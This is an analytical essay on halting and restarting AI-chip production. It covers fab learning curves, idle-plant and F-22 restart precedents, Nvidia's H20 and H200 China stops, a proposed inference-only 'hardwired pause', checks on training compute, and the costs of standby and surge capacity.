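Thompson had better data than the earlier study, so the top four rows deserve more weight. On those figures, a two-year halt would make chips more expensive but not unaffordable. Nvidia sells its AI chips for several times what they cost to make, and customers who had waited two years would probably accept a higher price. However, the formula covers only cost and assumes that the production line can run. If the only maker of a part has closed, output stays at zero even if the engineers remember how to do their jobs.

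### What chip makers learn by making chips

The 80 per cent curve fits chip making reasonably well. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM, the working memory in computers, from 1974 to 1992. They found that costs fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output. As much as 90 per cent of a chip's early output could be faulty, but with experience this could fall below 10 per cent. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimated a learning rate of about 22 per cent from industry data for 2004 to 2019.

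These figures show how fast chip makers learn, but any estimate of how fast a stopped fab would lose know-how is still a guess. A fab should retain more than an aircraft plant because it stores its recipes and measurements in computers, though recipes do not capture everything. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that a company loses some of its knowledge when it transfers a new process to a different site, because part of what the engineers learned was specific to the place where they developed it. The paper also attributes learning to deliberate work on yields rather than to production volume alone. A halted fab might therefore preserve a good deal of its know-how by having its yield engineers continue to run experiments.

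If only one fab stopped, it could also relearn from others. Irwin and Klenow found that firms learned from their competitors' output, although they learned three times as much from each unit they produced themselves. Goldberg and colleagues found substantial learning across borders, and suggest that chip designers and equipment suppliers carry knowledge between the manufacturers they work with. In a worldwide halt, no manufacturer would be gaining experience that the others could later learn from.

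A halt can also delay the next process generation, which lets a fab print smaller features. Engineers develop it partly by running the current one, where they learn which steps cause defects, and sales pay for the research. How much experience carries over is disputed. Irwin and Klenow found marginally significant carryover in only two of the seven DRAM generations. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found pervasive carryover in EPROMs, an older type of memory chip that keeps its data without power. Goldberg and colleagues found that experience with one technology helped with others in the same foundry. Their evidence is probably the most relevant to TSMC because it is recent and concerns the same kind of company.

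A two-year halt could delay the next generation of chips by more than two years, because engineers might have to restore the old process before they could learn from it again. A government could avoid some of this delay by letting research lines continue, but the industry might then return with a better process than it had when it stopped.

### Fabs that stood empty

Several American chip makers have built fabs and then left them idle by choice. The dates and sums in the table come from the companies' announcements.

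| Fab | State when idle | Decision to open | First output | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Fab 42, Arizona | Finished building with no production machines; Intel postponed its opening in January 2014 | February 2017 | In full operation by October 2020 | About $7 billion to complete |
| Texas Instruments RFAB, Texas | Empty shell from 2006 | September 2009 | Planned for the end of 2010 | $172.5 million for used machines, plus fitting out |
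| Micron, Lehi, Utah | Unfinished fab; Micron stopped work in 1996 and later tested chips in part of it | Joint venture with Intel, January 2006 | Early 2007 | About $1.2 billion from each partner at first, shared with other sites |

These buildings stood idle for three to ten years without much harm because they contained little that could decay. They had no lithography machines whose mirrors needed protection and no production process that engineers could forget. When the buildings were due to open, their owners could bring in experienced people from fabs that were already running.

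The time to first output depended heavily on the machines. Texas Instruments could plan to ship within about 15 months because it bought equipment from Qimonda, a bankrupt memory maker, and used it for analogue chips, which do not need the most advanced processes. Intel needed more than three and a half years to bring Fab 42 into full operation with a leading-edge process. If a leading-edge fab were dismantled but its building left standing, restarting it would probably take closer to the time Intel needed, provided the equipment makers were still in business.

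The Lehi fab was later equipped, and Micron made a memory chip there. Micron stopped developing that chip and sold the plant to Texas Instruments for $900 million in 2021. Texas Instruments took over in October and began making its own chips there in December 2022, about 14 months later. The plant had machines and many experienced workers, but the new owner had to change the equipment and qualify different products. The plant had not sat idle for years, so this case does not directly measure decay. There seems to be no public record of a leading-edge line that stopped for several years with its machines in place and then resumed.

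### The F-22 and plutonium pits

The F-22 stealth fighter shows how expensive it can be to restart a closed production line. The United States decided in 2009 to end production after 187 aircraft, although the Air Force had originally wanted 381. RAND, a research institute, estimated that building 75 more after a shutdown would cost about $17 billion in 2008 dollars, according to Fortune's *Congress Considers Rebooting F-22* (2016). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *House Panel Calls for F-22 Restart Study* puts the cost at more than $19 billion, including the cost of shutting the line down.

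In 2016, the Air Force estimated the cost of restarting production to build 194 more F-22s. It expected to spend $9.869 billion over five years before normal production could resume, according to The War Zone's *Here's the F-22 Production Restart Study the USAF Has Kept Secret*. Buying the aircraft would cost another $40.4 billion, according to an Air Force statement in Fighter Sweep's *F-22 Restart Officially a No Go* (2017). The total is about $259 million per aircraft, including $51 million for the restart. This estimate doesn't independently confirm RAND's, because the Air Force relied largely on RAND's work and spent only about $37,000 on the study.

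Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson said the initial work to restart F-22 production, which she described as machining and tooling, would cost $7 billion to $10 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22*. But redesign was the largest item in the start-up budget. The aircraft's electronics dated from the 1990s, and suppliers had stopped making some of the components. The government had stored the production tools for possible reuse, which helped with the tooling but did not keep those suppliers in production.

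Fabs would share part of this problem. After a long halt, a fab might find that nobody still made the control electronics for its older machines. It would be less likely to pay for redesigning an obsolete product, since chip designers replace their products every year or two anyway. It could also spread the cost of a restart over far more units than the Air Force, which had only 194 aircraft. If a chip maker spread the same $9.869 billion over five million AI chips, a quarter of the number Epoch AI counts worldwide, it would add about $2,000 to the cost of each, while Nvidia's data-centre chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Fabs also have many commercial customers who could help pay for a restart, whereas the F-22 had only one customer because Congress had banned its export.

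Plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, have proved even harder to bring back. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver could make more than 1,000 a year. It stopped in 1989, after federal agents raided it over suspected environmental crimes, and the government later demolished it. Los Alamos National Laboratory did not complete a replacement pit approved for the stockpile until 2007, and had made only about 30 by 2011. In October 2024, it completed the first approved pit for a new warhead, the W87-1. Congress wants the country to be able to make 80 a year by 2030, but the responsible agency has said it will miss this date. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that reaching that capacity would cost $18 billion to $24 billion or more.

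Much of this money goes on buildings for safely handling and guarding plutonium, which no fab needs. The government also has to certify new pits without testing a nuclear weapon, whereas a chip maker can test every chip. The government had thousands of old pits in storage, so for years it had little reason to hurry. Companies that had gone several years without new AI chips would be much more impatient. The demolition of Rocky Flats is more relevant to fabs, because it left the government without a working production line on which to train new staff or check old instructions. A country that dismantled its fabs would have the same difficulty.

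## Stopping one chip while the factory makes another

A government could forbid one kind of chip and let the same factories make others. This is a product halt. In a capacity halt, the factory itself stops. Both reduce output of the forbidden chip to zero, but during a product halt the engineers keep working, the machines stay calibrated and most suppliers still have orders. This mostly avoids the losses that make a long capacity halt expensive.

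Restarting is hard because other products have taken the forbidden chip's place. A fab can start only a limited number of wafers a day, and customers book that capacity well in advance. Once the fab has given the chip's production slots to another customer, the chip's owner has to wait for new ones. Capacity for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging is limited and booked in the same way. The fab also needs the chip's masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern for each layer. It can store these, so they delay a restart only if someone has thrown them away or an agreement required their destruction.

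A product halt is harder to check than a capacity halt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists satellite images and electricity monitoring as ways to confirm that a fab has shut down. To confirm that a running fab makes only authorised designs, inspectors have to go inside. They would at least have few fabs to visit. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. If the parties banned all new AI chips, the treaty's notes would still have monitors check that each fab was making only non-AI chips (a product halt) or had closed for good (a capacity halt).

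### Nvidia's H20

Nvidia has stopped and restarted chips for China several times since 2025, while TSMC's fabs kept running. The first was the H20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier US limits on exports to China. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it. Nvidia could no longer sell the H20 in its main market, and it took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold chips and purchase commitments. The cost came from this unwanted inventory, since no fab had to cool down or requalify its machines.

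In July 2025 the US government reversed course, and Nvidia said it expected to receive licences. By then Nvidia had given up its booked capacity, and TSMC was using it for other chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told journalists in Beijing that making new H20s from scratch could take nine months, according to the technology news site The Information.

That is longer than the four to five months estimated earlier for a leading-edge line that starts empty after a short stop. On the same figures, producing, packaging and testing a chip takes about 13 to 17 weeks, which leaves 22 to 26 weeks of Huang's nine months unaccounted for. Nvidia did not publish a breakdown, but it would most likely have had to wait for manufacturing slots, memory and packaging. It could presumably have shortened the wait by taking capacity from its own more profitable chips, but it had little reason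 to. A government that badly wanted a banned chip back could order manufacturers to give it priority, so the nine-month figure is better evidence of how long a commercial restart takes than of how long an urgent one would.

The H20 revival did not last. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and in August 2025 Nvidia told suppliers to stop work on it, according to press reports citing unnamed sources. If production had gone ahead in July, the new chips would have arrived around April 2026, after Washington had approved a more powerful chip.

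### The H200 in 2026

That chip was the H200. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department issued the rule in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use. Exports also could not reduce the production capacity available to American buyers, which made allocating production slots a legal matter as well as a commercial one.

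Nvidia restarted H200 production for China early in 2026 and had reportedly made about 250,000 chips by early March. The Financial Times then reported, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia had stopped production and moved its capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin, its next generation of AI chips. In mid-March Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said the company was restarting H200 production because it had received orders.

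Nvidia could therefore reverse its decision in about two weeks, but TSMC could not necessarily change its output as quickly. TSMC makes the H200 on a 4-nanometre process and Vera Rubin's processor on a 3-nanometre one, so it can't automatically use a wafer slot for one chip to make the other. The packaging lines are probably easier to share. If Nvidia still had wafers in process when it announced the restart, it could have had those finished first.

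Sales to China then proved harder to restart than production. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a November 2026 Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000, according to unnamed sources. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes both the H20 and the H200, to China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips there in the previous quarter. Kress did not give a reason for the stop or say whether it was permanent.

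If the figure of 600,000 is right, the March restart probably produced many chips, though some of the Hong Kong stock may predate the restart. The stockpile also makes the latest halt easy to undo, because Nvidia and Beijing could put those chips into Chinese data centres within weeks of an agreement, before TSMC had finished any new wafers.

Nvidia can afford such halts because customers are waiting for its other chips. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Kress said on the same earnings call that new US export rules would not reduce total revenue because of the backlog for chips such as Vera Rubin. A ban on every chip that can train frontier models would also stop production of Vera Rubin, so the fabs would need something else to make.

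### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, a group of researchers published a working paper proposing a solution to that problem: fabs would stop making "training-capable" chips and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing AI models but are of no practical use for training new ones. They call this a hardwired pause. The paper has 26 authors, according to one of them, the AI researcher David Krueger (Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*). The Berkeley professors who wrote in Mint, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, are also in the group.

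Holliday describes the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* as a "temporary but durable" stop to frontier training, for perhaps ten years. It assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other has paused. Production of training-capable chips stops. Inference-only chips take time to arrive, so governments register the existing chips and verify that nobody is training on them. Once enough inference-only chips are available, governments phase out the training-capable ones so that they cannot be used in a new race.

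Holliday says the United States could also pause alone for a time, which might make China interested in joining. Fithian thinks outsiders could slow a superpower that refused to take part, because it would struggle to build the whole supply chain at home, but that imposing a pause would be much harder than agreeing on one. The ten-year version therefore depends on both governments.

### How a chip can run a model without training it

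An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, plus a procedure for using them. In inference a chip takes an input x and calculates an output from the weights w:

y = f(x, w)

In training it also measures the error L of that output, works out how L would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts all the weights to make the error smaller:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w), the gradient, is the list of those sensitivities, and η is the size of the adjustment. A developer repeats this step a vast number of times across thousands of chips. Training hardware therefore has to calculate gradients, keep the intermediate results they depend on, write new weights, and exchange updates with many other chips at high speed, none of which plain inference requires. A designer could leave out or restrict any of these functions. Holliday says only that an inference-only chip would restrict operations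 that training needs and could also refuse to run any model that had not passed safety standards.

The most rigid design fixes the weights in the silicon. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, sells one such chip, the HC1, which holds Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with eight billion weights. The newsletter article *Hardwired* reports that TSMC makes the chip on a 6-nanometre process, with a die of 815 square millimetres. Taalas claims that it generates about 17,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. Independent testers had not confirmed this when the article appeared, and speed for one user does not measure a chip's total output. AMD has since bought Taalas, according to an August 2026 SiliconANGLE report cited in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026).

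The training step above cannot work on the HC1, because the chip has nowhere to write a new w. It does have ordinary memory for small add-on sets of weights that adapt the model to a particular task. Somebody would have to train these add-ons on other hardware, and they modify the old model without replacing it.

Other inference chips are much less restrictive. Amazon's Inferentia and Groq's chips are especially efficient at inference, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says users could probably repurpose some of these chips for training without much effort, and cites someone who had done this with Inferentia. It says that an agreement would require manufacturers to make future chips deliberately bad at training. It rates this approach as moderately feasible and estimates that it would take one to four years.

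A third approach would leave the chip fully capable but require permission to use it. Petrie (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip, which would enable essential logic only if they had recently received authorisation. Whoever issued the authorisations could end such a pause in a day, without new hardware. By contrast, nobody can convert a chip with fixed weights into one that can train models, so resuming training would require manufacturing new chips.

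### Who would buy inference-only chips?

An obvious commercial objection to a chip with one model built in is that the model soon goes out of date. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but the HC1, which has that model built in, did not appear until February 2026. Mint concedes that the rapid turnover of frontier models limits demand for such chips today, but argues that a pause would remove this problem because the approved model would still be the best available several years later.

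Model size is another difficulty, because at the HC1's density a model with a trillion weights would fill about 125 chips. A more advanced manufacturing process would reduce that number, but the chips would still have to pass data to one another quickly, and nobody has yet publicly shown this working for a model as large as the ones people would want during a pause.

Even a successful inference-only chip might not keep the fabs busy. In the earlier example, 100 AI chips are in service and a fab can make 50 a year. If each new chip did the work of one old chip, the fab could replace the stock in two years at full output. After that, it would need to make only 20 a year to replace worn-out chips, unless people used more AI. If each new chip did the work of ten old ones, ten would be enough, and the fab could make them in under three months. A better inference-only chip therefore makes the plan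 more dependent on growing demand.

Demand would probably grow, since many businesses are still learning to use the models they already have, and cheaper inference would encourage them. Krueger says the plan would not ruin the US economy, and the Mint paper expects countries to keep benefiting economically from inference. It also warns that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them. High prices would hold back the use of AI and therefore reduce orders for chips. Fabs that also make processors for phones and laptops have some protection against a shortfall, but a fab that cannot replace lost AI orders will slow down even if it is not required to.

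The design of the chip also determines which suppliers stay in business. The HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. If chips like it replaced Nvidia's, the wafer fabs would still have work, but much of the high-bandwidth memory and packaging industry would lose its main customers. For these firms, the product halt would have the same effects on staff and equipment as a capacity halt.

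A chip with more memory would do less to hinder a restart. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, point out that generating text takes little computation but a lot of memory, and that a GPU's arithmetic units run at less than 10 per cent of their capacity during this work. Manufacturers could respond with chips that have less arithmetic power and more memory. Supplying these chips would help memory makers keep their skills, though not necessarily the skills needed to make the fastest kind of memory. A government that wanted an easy restart would have reason to prefer these chips to the HC1 type, as long as it was confident that they were useless for training.

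### Switching back to training chips

If governments end a hardwired pause and allow training-capable chips again, the manufacturer first needs a design. To reuse an old one, it has to retrieve or remake the masks and find a fab that still runs the right process. A new design takes about 18 months to go from a detailed description of the circuits to a first working chip. The manufacturer then has to obtain production slots, memory and packaging, and make the chips in volume.

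| Situation when the ban ends | Time to first new chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Old design, masks kept, slots and parts available | 3–4 months | Production, packaging and test |
| Old design, but other products have the slots | About 9 months | Huang's estimate for the H20 |
| New design, slots and parts available | Just under 2 years | 18 months of design, then 3–4 months of production |
| New design, memory or packaging plants closed | Perhaps 2–4 years | Rough guess, given that Intel needed more than three and a half years to equip Fab 42 |

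These times run from the decision to resume. Chip designers could shorten them by starting earlier, if the agreement allowed them to design training chips during the pause. The first two rows are realistic after a pause of a year or two. After ten years, an old design would be a poor choice. Nvidia's best data-centre chip in 2016 was the P100, and no developer would now order it for a frontier training run. The fab might also have converted the old production line to a newer process.

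After the first new training chips came off the line, the world would still have to rebuild its stock. If a fifth of the stock dropped out each year, as in the earlier example, 11 of the original 100 chips would remain after ten years without new production. If governments completed the phase-out, none would remain. From zero, with the whole line back on training chips, the stock would reach 50 after one year of full output, 90 after two and 122 after three. However, by the time of the restart, people would depend on the inference-only chips that the line had been making. If the fab therefore gave only half its capacity to training chips, it would need more than seven years to rebuild a stock of 100.

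Training power would recover faster than the number of training chips. Fabs that had made inference-only chips for ten years would have kept improving their processes, and some of that experience should help with training chips too. Fifty new training chips could then do far more than the 100 old ones, so training power could rise very steeply a few years after the pause ended. The main difference from a capacity halt of the same length is that after a halt, the industry would first have to recover its old skills.

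The pause would be easiest to abandon in its first few years, when most of the old chips would still be in data centres under supervision. A government that withdrew then could use them for training again almost at once. Withdrawing would become less useful as chips left service, although a country could still reinstall chips it had stored in a warehouse rather than shredded. The case for shrinking the stock is that it protects each country against sudden cheating by the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) warns that if compute keeps growing during a pause, a country that secretly resumes work catches up with the frozen frontier sooner.

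An article in Mint by the same authors suggests that some of the lost ability could be kept through scientific "preserves" under international control, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. A steady order for even a few thousand such chips a year would give designers and manufacturers a reason to keep the masks, software and skills up to date. But it would also leave some training chips for a government to seize.

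### Checking that nobody is training

Until inference-only chips arrive, the pause relies on proving that ordinary AI chips are doing only inference. The Alignment Forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that this is not yet possible to a high standard. Its author would be confident that checks substantially slowed training only if they met at least one of three conditions. The chips could prove that declared work took up more than 95 per cent of their computation. Operators could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes to destroy the progress of any hidden training run. Or inspectors could recompute outputs closely enough to leave less than 0.01 per cent of the output channel's capacity for smuggling data. The author knows of no prototype that meets any of these conditions.

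Fithian agrees that the tools are still in development and will take time, but he replies that an enforcer need only catch very large violations. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current frontier model, took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and he says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. It would be difficult to divert that much equipment for months while pretending to use it for something else.

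Governments would also have to know who owns the chips. Fithian argues that AI chips leave long paper trails because companies declare them to claim tax deductions, and Krueger says that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. That is far more optimistic than Epoch AI's count, though governments can demand records that Epoch AI cannot. Even if Krueger is right, up to about 20,000 of the roughly 20 million chips worldwide could be missing. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of enforcement research, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on an earlier Nvidia chip, but that active concealment may raise this threshold. The missing chips would be dangerous only if one party could gather a large share of them in one operation.

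The margin would also narrow over time. Mint accepts that cheating would become easier to hide as training algorithms improved, and makes the length of the pause depend on the speed of that improvement. If Astra needed 100,000 H100-equivalents, a tenfold gain in efficiency would bring a model like it down to the 10,000 threshold. On that measure, the pause could last ten years only if efficiency improved by no more than about 26 per cent a year. Astra's chips are probably faster than H100s, so efficiency could improve somewhat faster without shortening the pause. A cheat would also have to surpass Astra, not just match it, to advance the frontier.

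New chips are easier to control than existing ones. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reaches the same conclusion. As the old stock disappeared, inspectors could shift their attention from many data centres to a few fabs, where they would have to confirm that each new design was useless for training. But if suitable chips take one to four years to develop, checks would be weakest at the start of the pause, when the stock of training-capable hardware was largest.

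## What it costs to keep capacity warm, and to surge

If a halt leaves a fab with nothing it may sell, the owner has to weigh the monthly cost of keeping it warm against the cost of restarting it from cold. The monthly cost depends on which expenses continue after wafer production stops.

### What a fab costs when it makes nothing

The cost modeller IC Knowledge divides the cost of a finished wafer into the blank wafer, direct and indirect labour, depreciation, equipment maintenance, facilities and consumables, according to the chip-industry site SemiWiki. Depreciation is the price of the machines and buildings, spread over the years the company expects to use them.

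At a leading-edge fab, the machines cost far more than anything else. The research firm TechInsights puts equipment at well over two-thirds of the cost of a wafer and labour at less than 2 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive*. Depreciation was a smaller share of TSMC's costs from 2004 to 2018, at roughly 40 per cent. That figure is based on a Georgetown University analysis of its accounts, described by SemiWiki, in which depreciation took about 25 per cent of revenue and other costs about 36 per cent. The share is probably lower because TSMC also ran older fabs whose machines it had already written off, and because the total seems to include research and administration.

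The table is a rough guide to what happens to each cost when output falls.

| Cost | At half output | In warm standby | In cold shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | Continues in full | Continues in full | Continues in full |
| Labour | Mostly continues | Mostly continues | Guards and safety staff only |
| Energy | Falls by less than half | Air systems, pumps and heaters still run | Very little |
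| Maintenance | Mostly continues | Mostly continues | Very little |
| Materials | Fall by about half | Very little, unless the fab runs test wafers | None |

Depreciation is the largest cost, but it doesn't affect the choice between keeping a plant warm and letting it go cold, because the owner has already bought the machines and can't get the money back by switching them off. Interest on the loans that paid for them might bankrupt the owner, but it is also the same either way. The cost of standby is what the owner spends on staff, energy, maintenance and test wafers beyond what a cold plant would need.

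The consultancy BCG estimates that building a leading-edge fab for completion in 2026 and running it for ten years would cost $35 billion to $43 billion. If two-thirds of the midpoint is equipment, everything else comes to $13 billion, or about $108 million a month. Standby should cost less, because the $13 billion includes the building and the materials for full production, but a fab that ran many test wafers would come closer to the monthly figure. That figure is only an order of magnitude, since the estimates of total cost and equipment share may not define costs in the same way.

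### Micron's charge for idle machines

Memory makers had to pay for idle machines in 2022 and 2023, when demand for their chips collapsed. Micron described the imbalance between supply and demand as the worst in 13 years. It first cut the number of wafers it started by about 20 per cent, according to Semiconductor Digest, and the cut was approaching 30 per cent by June 2023 (Micron, *Further reducing wafer starts to approach 30% in both DRAM and NAND*, 2023).

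A fab running well below its normal rate spreads its fixed costs over fewer wafers. Chip makers report the excess cost as an underutilisation charge. They expense some of it immediately and add the rest to the cost of chips in stock, which reduces profits when they sell those chips. In March 2023, Micron's chief financial officer, Mark Murphy, forecast a charge of about $1.1 billion for that fiscal year, up from an earlier forecast of $900 million (Insider Monkey, *Micron Technology, Inc. (NASDAQ:MU) Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*).

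That is about $92 million a month for a company that was still running most of its capacity. But it's a poor measure of what standby costs, because much of it may be depreciation, which Micron would have had to record even if it had switched the idle machines off. Micron's *Form 10-Q* (2023) reports $1.915 billion of depreciation and amortisation in the quarter to November 2023, almost the same as the $1.921 billion of a year earlier. At that rate, a quarter of its plant would account for about $1.9 billion of depreciation a year, more than the entire underutilisation charge.

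### When standby is worth paying for

Suppose that a pause will last T months and that keeping a plant warm costs w a month. If the owner shuts the plant down instead, a restart will cost an extra R and take L months longer. Each month of lost output is worth v, after subtracting the materials and other costs of making it. Let p be the chance that the plant will restart at all. Standby is then worth paying for as long as

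wT < p(R + vL)

The left side is what the owner pays to stay warm. The right side is the expected cost of having gone cold.

In an illustrative case, w is $100 million a month, R is $1.5 billion, v is $500 million a month, L is nine months and p is 0.6. A restart from cold would cost $1.5 billion plus $4.5 billion in output lost over nine months, or $6 billion in total. Multiplying by p gives $3.6 billion, which would pay for 36 months of standby. The owner should therefore keep the plant warm for a two-year pause and let it go cold for a five-year one. The table changes one number at a time.

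| Case | Break-even length of pause |
|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 36 months |
| Standby costs $50 million a month | 72 months |
| Chance of a restart is 0.3 | 18 months |
| Cold shutdown adds four months instead of nine | 21 months |
| A month's output has no value | 9 months |

Most of the benefit of standby comes from the output it saves, so how long it is worth paying for depends heavily on v, the value of a month's output. For the owner, v is mostly profit. For society, it should also include the benefit to customers, which could make it higher. But a government that halted production because it thinks the chips are dangerous may consider a month without them harmless or even useful. If v is zero, standby is worth paying for only up to nine months. If each month of output would do more than about $167 million of net harm, standby is never worth paying for, because the harm avoided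 by restarting later exceeds the $1.5 billion restart cost.

The relevant v, however, is the value of the chips after the pause has ended. Society will want them quickly if production resumes because researchers have found a way to make AI safe, but may prefer nine more months without them if it resumes because an agreement has collapsed. If the two cases are equally likely and the stakes are equal, v averages zero.

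The rule also depends on the owner knowing how long the pause will last. An owner who expected every year that the pause would end within 12 months would keep paying, since $1.2 billion is less than $3.6 billion. After ten years the owner would have paid $12 billion, twice the full cost of a restart from cold. Learning more about the danger may also change the odds of a restart, which the rule holds fixed.

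R and L grow during a long pause as staff and suppliers leave, but v may shrink because the plant's products go out of date. A fab kept warm for ten years could end up ready to make chips that few people want. Chip makers could once reuse 60 to 70 per cent of their equipment when they moved to a new process, but that share is collapsing at the most advanced processes, according to Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*.

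An owner could reduce the bill by keeping only part of the plant warm. If the EUV machines needed nine months to recover from a cold shutdown and everything else needed three, keeping the EUV machines warm would cut the delay to three months. A standby scheme would also have to support the makers of essential parts, since even a warm fab can't restart without those parts.

### Raising output above normal

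Standby gets a plant back to its old rate. To make up for lost output or missed growth, the industry would need surge capacity, the ability to go above that rate at short notice. The limit is whichever input is scarcest:

finished chips = min(processors, memory, packaging)

The scarcest input limits how many AI chips the industry can finish. Suppose it has enough processors for 130 chips, enough memory for 100 and enough packaging capacity for 115. It can finish 100. Doubling the supply of processors would add none, and raising memory output by half would add only 15, because packaging would then be the limit. Lithography limits how quickly the supply of processors and memory can grow, since processor fabs and advanced memory fabs both need ASML's machines. Electricity limits how many finished chips can be used, since a data centre with enough power for 90 chips can't run 100.

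Chipmakers had little room to surge production in 2026. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank IFP, found that processor wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging were all oversubscribed. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had said in November 2025 that demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could supply. Samsung planned to increase its high-bandwidth memory capacity by nearly 50 per cent by the end of 2026, but because it had only a fifth of the market, this would add about 10 per cent to world supply. SK Hynix and Micron were building new fabs that would not reach mass production until 2027 at the earliest.

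When every production line is full, the quickest way to make more of one chip is to make less of another. TSMC's advanced processes share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools, so it can move some capacity between them. IFP cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI chips would take about 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. If TSMC gave all of that output to AI chips, the supply of AI processors on that process would rise by two-thirds in 2026, but by only about 16 per cent in 2027. The more capacity the industry already devotes to AI chips, the less it can divert from phone and laptop chips.

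The alternative is to build spare capacity in advance. Equipment and buildings for 50,000 wafers a month on the newest processes cost an estimated $28 billion to $30 billion, according to Creative Strategies. Leaving a tenth of that capacity idle would tie up about $3 billion in equipment and buildings, and the equipment would go out of date even if unused.

An empty shell is much cheaper because it leaves out the machines. BCG says that expanding or retrofitting an existing site can save one to two years of development compared with starting from scratch. Some companies already build more floor space than they need at first. But a shell doesn't shorten the wait for lithography machines, so its owner might also need to reserve places in ASML's order book. A fab slowed to half output can surge without new construction because it already has the machines to double its production.

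### Did the memory cuts cause the shortage?

Demand recovered strongly after Micron's slowdown. By September 2023 most phone and computer makers had used up their excess stocks and prices had started to turn upward, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023). Two years later, memory was in short supply. IFP reports that SK Hynix had essentially sold out its 2026 capacity by October 2025, and that Micron said in December it could meet only half to two-thirds of customers' demand. Nvidia reportedly cancelled new gaming chips for 2026 because of the shortage.

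Cuts in investment are a more plausible cause than the machines left idle in 2023, because Micron still had those machines and could start more wafers once prices recovered. Micron cut its capital spending at the same time as its output, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022). In the quarter to November 2023 it spent $1.8 billion on property, plant and equipment, 27 per cent less than a year earlier. A fab takes years to build and equip, so a project that a company postponed in 2023 could easily have been missing in 2025 or 2026.

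It is unclear how much this contributed. At the end of November 2023, Micron still had $2.88 billion of equipment that it had not put into service, so machines were not its immediate constraint. Demand from AI companies also grew so fast that memory might have run short without any cuts. Micron had expected some of this growth. In March 2023, while cutting production, it told investors that an AI server could need up to eight times as much DRAM as an ordinary one (*Fiscal Q2 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2023).

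If investment was part of the cause, a slowdown in AI-chip production could have a similar delayed effect. Fabs could return to their old output within months, but the industry might be short of capacity two or three years later because nobody ordered new plants during the slowdown. To prevent this, a government could let companies keep building fab shells, but the industry would then expand faster after the pause.

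### The standby vaccine plants

The US government has paid to keep factories ready in other industries. Vaccines for the 2009 flu pandemic arrived too late for much of the population, so in 2012 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) contracted with three organisations to build or refit vaccine plants: Emergent in Baltimore, Novartis (later replaced by CSL Seqirus) in North Carolina, and Texas A&M University. HHS wanted to be able to deliver 50 million doses within four months of a flu pandemic.

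GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit for Congress, puts the government's spending on the basic contracts at about $400 million. The plant operators added about $205 million. Emergent's contract also allowed the government to buy "warm base maintenance" and surge production, according to HHS (2012).

The government then placed only six orders with the plants before the Covid-19 pandemic, worth $33 million in total, or about $4 million a year. Officials and one operator said that keeping a single plant ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. A government review in 2018 found that two of the plants were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7 per cent. Officials avoided formally declaring plants ready because they would then have had to pay fees they had no money for.

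The plants were supposed to take on commercial work, but other drug makers hesitated to use them because they worried that the government would displace them in an emergency. Customers might also hesitate to use a chip factory that made other products while a government held the right to switch it back to AI chips.

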